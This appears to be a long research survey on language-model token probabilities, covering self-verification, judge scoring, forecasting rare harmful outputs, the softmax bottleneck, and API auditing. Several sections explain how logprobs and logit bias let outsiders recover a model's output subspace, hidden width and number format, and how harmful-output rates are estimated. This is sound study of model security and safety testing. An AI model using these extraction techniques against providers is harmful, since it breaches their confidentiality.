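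On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.582, only slightly better than guessing, while the probabilities behind them reached 0.873. Across all six combinations of model and problem set, the verdicts scored between 0.52 and 0.70 and the probabilities between 0.70 and 0.87.

Qwen2.5 answered 1,319 GSM8K problems and got about 107 wrong. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 5% of the answers, or 66. A random selection would catch about five errors. Selecting the 66 answers with the lowest probability of YES catches about 33, or 31% of the errors. The method was less effective for Llama 3.1 8B, catching 12% of its errors on the same problems.

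A user who sees only text could estimate the probability of YES by asking for the verdict many times and counting, but this works badly because most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In the Qwen2.5 test, 1,260 of the 1,319 were within 0.02 of one end. If two answers have true YES probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, 20 repetitions will all return YES 82% of the time for the first and 98% of the time for the second, so the two usually look identical. The first needs about 300 repetitions to have a 95% chance of producing even one NO. With logprobs, one request per answer is enough to tell them apart. Such small differences matter because the model approves many of its own mistakes, and the reviewer has to find those mistakes among the answers marked YES.

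Researchers who have the model's weights can do better still. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations, and it caught 40% of Qwen2.5's errors on GSM8K within the same 5% budget. But it needed thousands of labelled answers, and it didn't travel well. When they trained it on one set of problems and applied it to the other, the simple YES probability beat it in five cases out of six. (The two sets also differed in numerical precision and in the length limit on answers, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.)

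### Graded verdicts

Companies and researchers often use one model to grade another's work, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. Logprobs let them replace the single grade with an average of all the grades the judge might have given, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge gives two essays a 4, each with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is on 5 for the first essay and on 2 for the second. The averages are 4.4 and 3.2, a large difference between essays that received the same written grade. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that using only the most likely grade loses information that an average preserves.

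*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average of a judge's grade distribution consistently did better than the most likely grade, whether the judge scored answers singly, in pairs or in lists. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that scoring from the full distribution usually beat taking the judge's single output, although the best grading scale varied by judge and dataset.

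A user without logprobs can ask for the grade repeatedly and take the average. Ten repetitions would be enough to tell these two essays apart. If single grades typically vary by half a point, two essays whose averages differ by only 0.1 might need about 200 repetitions each. Repeated grading is therefore a reasonable substitute for logprobs in a small study, but it is expensive for a benchmark with thousands of answers.

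### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company that tests a model on a thousand requests and then serves millions will see behaviour that never appeared in testing. At a million requests a day, a harmful response with a probability of one in a million turns up about once a day. The company can use token probabilities to identify such risks in advance.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each request the probability that the model's response to it shows the behaviour in question. Most of the danger lies in the few requests with the highest probabilities. The researchers took the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and transformed them so that they should fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. They then extended the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

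The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, but a simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time.

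Prompt scoring gives the exact probability of a specific string, but people who worry about harm usually want to know the probability of a behaviour. A model can give the same dangerous instructions in countless wordings, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour. If 10,000 wordings each had a probability of one in 100 million, the behaviour would have a probability of one in 10,000, and a researcher who scored a single wording would underestimate it by a factor of 10,000.

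Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and looking for a keyword that would mark a response as useful to an attacker. Their forecasts of the worst request were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Text alone can therefore support such forecasts, at considerable expense, as long as the worst requests produce the behaviour often enough for it to appear in a few hundred responses.

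Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to cover all the wordings with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, collected responses from it, and corrected for its higher rate of harmful responses. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, that response counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful one. If half the responses are harmful and each has this weight, the estimate for the original model is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about that size.

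They also showed how much ordinary testing misses. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent changes in wording also affected the results. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but one of 25 paraphrases raised it to 0.19. A precise probability for one request can therefore be a poor predictor of how the model will respond to real users, who will ask in many different ways.

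For importance sampling, researchers need the model's weights to make the unsafe version, but correcting for its use requires only the original model's probability for each response, which prompt scoring would provide. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work might build the unsafe version from output probabilities and control over the start of the reply. An outside researcher could also use a different, open model to generate harmful responses, but if it writes very differently from the model under study, a few responses will dominate the estimate and make it unreliable.

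Even full access to a model doesn't settle how often it produces very rare outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a given token the top choice when the true frequency is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The models tested had one, two or four layers and were far smaller than any commercial model. The estimation methods use internal activations, which logprobs do not include. The methods differed in bias, and the best one depended on whether it was worse to miss a danger or to raise a false alarm.

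### Reasoning models and short lists

Logprobs are less useful for reasoning models, because the reasoning trace often determines the answer before the model writes it. If a model concludes A after 60% of its possible traces and B after the other 40%, the logprob of whichever answer it writes will be close to 0, meaning a probability close to 1. To estimate the 60%, a researcher has to run the model several times, and then counting the answers works about as well as reading their logprobs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses four attempts per question by default, and 32 on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. An estimate of the 60% would typically be off by 24 percentage points with four attempts and by 9 with 32.

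Reasoning has a similar effect on judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that a judge that reasons first tends to concentrate its probability on one grade, so the average barely differs from the grade the judge writes. Skipping the reasoning often improved the results, by 6.5 percentage points in one comparison that used the average.

However, token probabilities still carry some information after a model has reasoned. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also has the model state a confidence after its answer and reads the probabilities of the digits. These probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.84 on questions like those in the model's training data, and 0.88 after further training aimed at calibration. Logprobs from reasoning models would therefore still be useful, but mainly for a confidence number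 that the developer has asked the model to write.

Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. Angell and colleagues propose sampling the reasoning trace and the answer together and weighting the pair, but they haven't tested this. To use this method, an outsider would need the probabilities of both the trace and the answer, and many providers hide the trace itself.

An interface with a limit of 20 tokens leaves out rare tokens, which is a problem for some uses but not others. Gulati and Wunder repeated their analysis with only the top 20 logprobs, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.0001, because YES and NO were almost always near the top of the list. The digits of a stated confidence and the grades on a short scale should usually be there too. For these uses, the few logprobs that OpenAI and Google have offered are nearly as good as the full vector.

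Seeing only the twenty most likely tokens isn't enough for the pillow experiment, since "water" may rank thousands of places lower. The user then learns only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's.

But a sentence can be rare without containing any rare tokens. A sentence of 15 tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, has a probability of about one in a million, yet every token would appear in a top-20 list. A researcher who can write the opening of the model's reply could look up each token's probability in turn and multiply them, which would take 15 requests. Anthropic and Google no longer let users write the opening of the reply on recent models, so this method doesn't work on those models even where logprobs are still available.

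### Which questions need the newest closed models

Most of this research used open-weight models, which supports the sceptic's last reply, that scientists don't need logprobs from commercial ones. Researchers can use Qwen or Llama to test how instruction tuning affects calibration, or whether an average grade beats a single one, and they can repeat the experiment next year on the same weights. Michaelov and colleagues, who prefer open weights for most research, advise against choosing a closed model merely because its maker reports better performance.

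They make an exception for research on how AI affects its users and on the harm that deployed systems can do, because this research should study the model people actually use. Rare behaviour is a clear example, because its frequency varies too much between models for one to stand in for another. Over 10,000 samples per request, Llama 3.2 1B gave at least one harmful answer to 99.5% of Angell and colleagues' requests, and Olmo 3 7B did so for 17.9%. Researchers could not work out the rate for the latest GPT or Claude from figures like these.

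Token probabilities also let researchers measure calibration. A hospital that uses a closed model needs to know whether answers the model gives a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time, and that depends on training that the company keeps secret. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how preference training had affected GPT-4's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine more recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outsiders can test the confidence that these models state in words, but they can't test the token probabilities of a model that doesn't return them.

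Researchers also don't know whether findings from small models hold for the most capable ones. Kim and Kang's largest model had 72 billion weights, and Angell and colleagues used much smaller ones. A researcher with access to only these models can't tell whether calibration gets better or worse in the most capable models.

For now, the people best placed to answer these questions work at the AI companies. Eight of the forecasting study's ten authors were at Anthropic, and the study used Claude's token probabilities, which the company has never offered to its customers. An outsider repeating the experiment on the same models would have to sample responses instead, and would need millions of them for the rarest behaviour.

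## How vocabulary size and the output layer shape the probabilities

When two models give the same sentence different probabilities, a researcher wants to know whether the difference comes from what the models learned or from how they were designed. The two design choices that matter most are the vocabulary size V and the hidden width d. Together they also determine how many of the numbers in a full vector of logprobs are independent, and so how much a provider reveals by returning it.

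### Why V logits hold only d independent numbers

In the last step before softmax, the server multiplies the hidden vector h by the output matrix W. The result is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

z = Wh = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + … + h_d w_d

Each column w_j is a list of V weights that stay the same for every prompt, so only the d numbers h_1 to h_d change. Every vector of logits the model can produce is therefore a linear combination of the same d columns and lies in a subspace of at most d dimensions. This is true for any kind of network that computes h. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden width of 4,096. Probabilities for 32,000 tokens could vary in 31,999 independent directions (one fewer than V because they must add up to 1), but this model's vary in at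 most 4,096.

Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). The name is slightly misleading, because multiplication by W causes the limit and softmax only preserves it. Logprobs differ from logits by the same amount for every token, and this shift can add one dimension. Subtracting the average logprob from each logprob removes the shift. It also subtracts each column's average from that column of W, so the result is a mixture of d adjusted columns with the same weights h_1 to h_d and has at most d dimensions.

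Take a toy model with three tokens, "sofa", "couch" and "floor", and a hidden width of 1. W is then a single column, say (1, 2, −1), and the hidden vector is a single number h. The logits are h, 2h and −h. If h is 1, the probabilities are 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035, and the logprobs are −1.35, −0.35 and −3.35.

A user who knows W and sees that "couch" is 1 above "sofa" can infer that h is 1. The logit of "floor" must then be 2 below that of "sofa", which gives a logprob of −1.35 − 2 = −3.35. In any model with three tokens, two probabilities determine the third because all three add up to 1. But here the user needs only one number, the gap between the first two logits, to work out all three probabilities.

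The same reasoning works at full size, and the user doesn't need to know W. Suppose a user has collected full vectors of logprobs for d prompts, none of them a mixture of the others. Any later vector is a mixture of these, apart from the shared shift. The user reads about d of its values, solves for the mixing weights, and computes the other V − d. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model with a width of 4,096, this reduces the requests needed for each further vector from 20,000 to about 800. The first d vectors still take many requests, but the user has to collect them only once and can share them with others. These vectors also determine the subspace, which people can use to identify a model or recover part of W.

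### What vocabulary size changes

A user can detect the subspace because V is much larger than d. As the user collects full vectors, the number of independent ones grows until it reaches d and then stops. If d were at least as large as V, W could produce any combination of logits and the user would find no such limit.

Byte-level models are of this kind. They read and write single bytes instead of tokens, so they have only about 256 possible outputs, and a width of a few thousand easily exceeds that. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that switching to such a model would fully prevent their attack but would be the most expensive defence, because the provider would have to train a new model. At four bytes per token, the simplest byte-level design would also take about four times as many steps to write the same text.

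Vocabulary size also determines how much data it takes to send a full vector of logprobs. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so at four bytes per number, the vector takes about 0.6 MB for each token of the reply, or about 300 MB for a 500-token answer. The top 20 logprobs take only 160 bytes per token if the server sends each as a four-byte number with a four-byte token ID, or a few hundred bytes in a more readable format.

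Because of this subspace, a provider that had published the output matrix W could in principle send much less data. It could send only the hidden vector, about 16 KB per token at a width of 4,096, and users could compute all 151,936 logprobs themselves. Bandwidth is therefore a weaker reason for withholding full logprob vectors than it first appears. But the provider would have to reveal W, which a secretive provider would want to protect.

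A list of the 20 most likely tokens covers about 0.013% of a vocabulary of 151,936. These tokens often hold most of the probability, but their share depends on how many continuations are plausible. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) measures that number with the effective support size, which is e raised to the entropy of the distribution. It equals k when k tokens are equally likely, and it is about 2.6 for the four-token example of the sleeping cat. If 40 tokens were equally likely, a top-20 list would leave out half the probability.

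The vocabulary size determines how many tokens share the probability that remains after the most likely ones. In a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, if the top 20 have a combined probability of 0.98, the other 151,916 share the remaining 0.02, an average of about one in 8 million each.

### Comparing models with different vocabularies

Suppose one model has "sofa" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.644. A second model splits the word into "so" and "fa", and gives "so" a probability of 0.70. This is higher because it covers every continuation that starts with the token "so", including other words. If the second model then gives "fa" a probability of 0.92, the whole word has a probability of 0.70 × 0.92 = 0.644, the same as in the first model. A researcher who compared only the first token's logprobs would wrongly conclude that the models give the word different probabilities.

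Perplexity has the same problem because it depends on the number of tokens. Suppose two models both give a passage of 1,000 bytes a total logprob of −600, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their average logprobs per token are −2.4 and −3, so their perplexities are about 11 and 20. The second model looks almost twice as bad, even though both give the passage the same probability. Dividing the total logprob by the number of bytes instead gives −0.6 for both.

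Subtracting the average logprob causes trouble as well, since the average runs over each model's whole vocabulary, including thousands of tokens that the other model lacks. Comparing the probabilities of complete strings avoids most of these difficulties, but it requires prompt scoring or something close to it. (A company that trains one model on another's probabilities faces the same mismatch.)

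### Whether the limit distorts the probabilities

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* argues that the limit makes language models worse. The paper considers a table of the true log probabilities of natural language, with a row for every context and a column for every token. It proves that if d is smaller than the table's rank minus 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is. It hypothesizes that the table's rank is high.

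In the three-token model, "sofa" can never be the single most likely token, because its weight of 1 lies between the other two, −1 and 2. A positive h makes "couch" the most likely token, and a negative h makes it "floor". Finlayson and colleagues note that a real model may also have such tokens, because their rows of W lie inside the region enclosed by the rows of other tokens.

But adding one dimension removes this particular problem. If the tokens' rows of W lie at different points on a circle around the origin, a hidden vector that points towards one token gives it the highest logit, and lengthening the vector raises that token's probability smoothly from 1/V towards 1. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that when d is at least 2, a model can give the top token the correct probability to any precision, for any vocabulary size.

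Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this from the top token to the top m. They prove that even an output matrix filled with random numbers can produce accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for rather large values of m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support the result. They also derive upper limits on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify, so the bottleneck is real, but it seems to affect tokens ranked well below the ones most users look at.

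According to Zucchet and colleagues, a well-chosen output matrix with a width of 2k can represent an equal split of the probability among any k tokens. At a width of 4,096, k can be as high as 2,048. This assumes an idealised network that always computes the ideal hidden vector. If the network makes small errors, the width in their construction grows by a further factor of log(V/k), which is about 7 when k is 200 and the vocabulary size V is 248,320.

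In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested whether the output matrix bottleneck explains the errors of actual models. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted an output matrix of width 2,560 to these distributions, with a freely chosen hidden vector for each context. It matched the distributions far better than even the largest trained Pythia model did, so the bottleneck can't be the main source of error on this sample.

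Izzo acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. The Pythia models made about 300 billion predictions in training, and it is unknown whether a matrix of this width would fit as well with many more contexts. Even so, the result is evidence against the 2017 hypothesis.

A narrow output layer can also impair training. After each prediction, the training software computes a correction for all V logits and passes it back through W, which compresses it into d numbers for the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that this step reduced the correction's size by 95–99% in five families of open models. They then trained eight models that differed only in the rank of the output matrix, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens of text to match what the lowest-rank model had achieved after 11 billion.

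In a second experiment, Godey and Artzi used an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. A model with a hidden width of 576 could in theory predict this language almost perfectly at any vocabulary size. Training worked for small vocabularies but became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest sizes it didn't work properly at any learning rate they tried. Vocabulary size and hidden width can therefore affect a model's probabilities even when the model can express the right ones.

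The effects are likely to be strongest among unlikely tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) discusses cases in which the bottleneck gives an unsuitable token more probability than a suitable one, so no cutoff can remove the unsuitable token without also removing the suitable one. When Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on artificial text with known probabilities, accuracy fell as the number of plausible next tokens rose, and the models gave too much probability to tokens that never came next. A larger hidden width helped in contexts with many plausible next tokens but made little difference in contexts with only one.

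The output layer's effect on the probabilities matters more for some research questions than others. A linguist who compares two very unlikely words, such as "leaves" and "water" as fillings for a pillow, may be measuring a side effect of the output layer as well as what the model has learned. The effect matters less to a safety researcher who wants to know how often a model writes something harmful. The server samples from these same probabilities, so they give the model's true rate of writing the text even if the output layer has affected them.

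### What a top-K list can reveal

Basri and Jacobs' result also matters for secrecy. If even a random matrix can produce the right probabilities for the most likely tokens, the information in a short list of logprobs is almost entirely about the prompt, with little about the particular matrix used to compute them.

A model's hidden width, d, limits the rank of its outputs, but a user needs values for more than d tokens to detect that limit. If the user records the logprobs of the same 20 tokens for thousands of prompts, the resulting table has 20 columns, so its rank can't exceed 20 even if d is 4,096.

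In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) measured how many top-ranked tokens are needed to rule out other models, using only the tokens' order and not their probabilities. For each ranking, they searched for the smallest k at which another model's output matrix could not put the same k tokens at the top in the same order. For rankings from Pythia 70M, which has a width of 512, a random matrix could no longer reproduce the order before k reached 100. A model of the same size trained on similar data could no longer reproduce half of the rankings by k = 370. In a single test on Olmo 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 100,352 and a width of 4,096, the smallest k that separated the base model from its instruction-tuned version was 2,481.

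A list of logprobs contains more information than the order of the tokens alone, so it might rule out other models somewhat sooner. But 20 tokens is far below all of these boundaries except perhaps the one for a random matrix.

This reassurance has two gaps. Basri and Jacobs' result concerns one output at a time, and it doesn't rule out a method that combines thousands of overlapping lists. The second gap, which matters more in practice, is the assumption that the user has to take whichever tokens rank highest. With logit bias, the user can push other tokens into the top K, and then the small K protects very little.

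### Low rank across whole sequences

The softmax bottleneck limits the probabilities of a single next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar limit across longer stretches of text. They define a table in which each row is a history, such as a prompt, and each column pairs a future (text that might follow) with a next token. Each entry is the token's centred logit, which is its logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit at that point. For the history "The cat slept on the", the future "sofa until" and the token "noon", the entry is the centred logit of "noon" after "The cat slept on the sofa until". A model has logit rank r if no such table, for any choice of histories and futures, has a rank above r.

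The table has to contain logits because, as *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) points out, they have far more structure than raw probabilities.

A small hidden width d doesn't guarantee a low logit rank. The columns for one future form a table of rank at most d, but each additional future produces a new set of hidden vectors and could add up to d to the rank. With enough histories, a thousand futures could raise it to 1,000d.

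Golowich and colleagues measured tables from open models with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. None of the tables had exactly low rank, so they examined the singular values, which measure how much each additional independent direction contributes. For OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.536. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the table becomes, whereas below 0.5 the required rank grows in proportion to the table. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, which suggests that the structure comes from training rather than the network's design.

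A fixed rank can still be enormous, though. If the exponent were exactly 0.536 and the table infinite, an approximation would need a rank of more than 10 trillion to capture 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. In a second, more persuasive measurement, the researchers compared the next-token probabilities from approximations of rank 5 to 500 with the model's real ones. The error fell steadily as the rank rose, and it followed a similar curve when they made the table 16 times larger.

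Golowich and colleagues also used this structure to generate text. They wrote the row for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. To produce a reply, they gave the model only these other prompts, each followed by the reply so far, and added up the resulting logits with the same weights. This worked even when the other prompts were random jumbles of tokens. In tests with 50 target prompts and replies of 15 tokens, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's real ones than were those of a version of the model from partway through training. However, they found the weights by querying the model on the target prompt itself. They expect that a different, weaker model could supply the weights, but they did not test this.

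They also prove that a model with an exactly low logit rank r is equivalent to a much simpler one. The simpler model stores r numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and computes the next logits from the result. An algorithm that can request logits can efficiently learn a close approximation of such a model. Real models have only approximately low logit rank, so the proof doesn't show that anyone could copy a commercial model this way.

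Full logits for one set of prompts contain information about the model's replies to quite different prompts, which is a concern for providers. Returning only top-20 lists would make this information much harder to exploit, because the method adds up the logits of the same token across many prompts, and a token on one prompt's list will often be missing from another's.

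## Checking which model a provider is serving

Different models have different subspaces, so a customer who can see enough logprobs can check which model produced them. Otherwise the customer has to trust the provider, because the text alone doesn't prove that the requested model wrote it.

A model can change without users being told, and sometimes without the provider knowing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

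A company that resells access can also save money by answering with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion weights and gets one with 8 billion. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the official weights.

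Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested three in detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The researchers also tried to identify the models behind 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Eleven failed the test, and three more gave suspicious results. Unstable service could explain some of the low scores, and the identification test can make mistakes, so this evidence doesn't prove substitution in any single case. But papers that relied on these services may have reported results for the wrong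 model.

A company can also sell another developer's open-weight model under its own brand, possibly in breach of the licence.

### Testing an output against a subspace

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues developed a test that uses the subspace to check whether an output came from a given model. The auditor collects about d full vectors of logprobs, enough to determine the model's subspace, and finds the weighted sum of these vectors closest to the output being checked. The output fits the model if almost no error remains, while a large error means that it came from a different model.

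In the three-token model, the logits of "sofa", "couch" and "floor" are h, 2h and −h, so the gap between "floor" and "sofa" is always twice the gap between "couch" and "sofa", in the opposite direction. An output with "couch" 1 above "sofa" and "floor" only 1 below "sofa" can't have come from that model. The relationship holds for every prompt, so the auditor doesn't need to know what hidden instructions the provider added.

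The researchers tried this on copies of Pythia 70M saved at different points in its training. An output from the copy saved at step 120,000 fitted that copy's subspace, but not the subspaces of similar models or of the copies saved just before and after it. The researchers describe the attribution as highly accurate, but they support this with a plot for only one output and give no error rate.

They also explain how an auditor could tell kinds of update apart.

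| Logprobs for the same prompt | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden instructions, or training that left the output matrix alone |
| Different | Differs in only a few directions | LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

The researchers derived these explanations mathematically but did not test them on real updates. They left an efficient method for recognising LoRA to future work.

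The number of independent vectors also gives an estimate of the hidden width. The estimate was exactly right for Pythia models with known widths of 512 to 1,024. In February 2024, the researchers collected nearly 6,000 vectors from GPT-3.5-turbo and got a width of between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and errors in the data can only make the estimate too high. The guess is plausible but far from certain, because it would take about 500 bad outputs to explain the difference and some models have widths that aren't powers of two, such as Qwen3.5-4B with 2,560. They also guessed from the width that GPT-3.5-turbo used around 7 billion weights for each token, though its total could be much higher.

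For a model of this size, finding the subspace would take about 82 million requests (4,096 vectors at 20,000 requests each). The researchers estimated the price at $410, or $2,724 if the interface returned slightly inconsistent results, as OpenAI's did. Without logprobs, the price would be $16,384. These figures date from early 2024, before OpenAI restricted the combination of logprobs and logit bias that the cheaper methods need.

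The test can also reveal that a company is selling someone else's open-weight model, even if hidden instructions make the model give a false name. A match is strong evidence of this, since two separately trained models would almost never share a subspace. But the company could avoid a match with a small amount of fine-tuning, so the lack of one proves little.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

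People could use a signature to settle disputes about which model produced an output, but only if others can't fake it. The subspace is an easy signature to fake, because anyone who has collected it can adjust an invented vector of logprobs to fit.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter test. Near the end of the computation, almost all current models scale the hidden vector to a standard length, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The remaining weights stretch and rotate the sphere into an ellipsoid, so a genuine output must lie on the ellipsoid as well as in the subspace. The researchers adjusted outputs from four open models to fit each other's subspaces. The ellipsoid test still identified the right model every time, by a margin of several orders of magnitude.

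All known ways of forging this signature require finding the ellipsoid, which has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients. For a model with a width d of 4,096, a forger would need about 8.4 million outputs, compared with 4,096 to find the subspace. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, a small model, and $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid would then take time that grows with the sixth power of d. A rough extrapolation gives thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights.

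Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the law could require providers to share their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user then sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the logprobs. But a dishonest user could save genuine outputs from different conversations and join them into a false one. The scheme also needs far more logprobs than users normally get. When the paper appeared, the researchers knew of only a handful of OpenAI models that would supply enough, and only through workarounds.

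An interface could instead return the order of the tokens without their probabilities. In their 2026 paper on token rankings, Finlayson and colleagues prove that constructing an output matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also tried to forge a small matrix of 128 rows and 64 columns. They usually failed when they had to match more than 50 rankings, and the matrices that did fit allowed none of 2,000 further rankings from the original. The signature is also sensitive to very small changes in the model's weights. After one training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122, the updated model could not produce any of the full rankings they tested.

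Complete rankings would let an attacker approximate the output matrix, so the researchers recommend returning only the top d tokens, where d is the model's width. For a width of 4,096, that is still about 200 times OpenAI's limit of 20. The person checking also needs the model's true output matrix, so customers of a closed model would have to rely on someone the provider trusts with it.

### The number format of the logits

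Twenty logprobs are enough to reveal which number format a provider uses to run a model, a detail providers rarely disclose. Formats differ in precision. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 uses 16 and is much coarser, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how to find the number format of a model's logits. If a server stores its logits in BF16, they all fall on the coarse grid of values that BF16 can represent. To get logprobs, the server subtracts the same number from every logit, which usually moves them off the grid. To test for BF16, the attacker looks for a single number that moves all the logprobs back onto the grid when added to each of them.

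*Precision extraction* gives an example with logprobs of −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594, all BF16 numbers up to rounding. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so the attacker can try each one as the first logit, calculate the implied shift, and test it on the other 19 logprobs. This takes milliseconds. The attacker tries the coarsest format first, and concludes that the logits are FP32 if no shift works for any coarser format.

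| Model | Format of the logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo | FP32 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | BF16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | FP32 |

For every model, the results from at least 97 of the 100 prompts agreed. The BF16 results are more informative than the FP32 ones, because the test also returns FP32 when it can't identify a format. If a server calculates its logits in BF16 and then scales them in FP32, the coarse grid of BF16 values can disappear. The test also doesn't show which format the rest of the model uses. A customer could still use it to notice that a provider had switched to a cheaper setup.

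### Detecting a change from one token

Most customers have the simpler question of whether the model has changed since last month. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output with its top logprobs. Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests because servers process requests in groups and use different hardware, so the test averages each token's logprob over several requests and checks whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain.

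One study tested logprob tracking on five open models, making 58 altered versions of each, some with only one step of fine-tuning. Logprob tracking separated the altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915. Repeating 100 algebra questions and comparing the scores reached 0.878, and an established statistical test on 50-token responses reached 0.670. At the prices the study used for GPT-4.1, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year with logprob tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the 50-token responses.

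The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They had no independent record of changes to check their findings against, and two providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

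Chauvin and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only text, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned logprobs. The test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature 0, tiny differences in the server's arithmetic determine which one is chosen, so the output varies. If "sofa" and "couch" are tied and an update raises the logit of "couch" by 0.1, then at a temperature of 0.01 "couch" becomes about 22,000 times as likely as "sofa", and "sofa" effectively disappears from the output.

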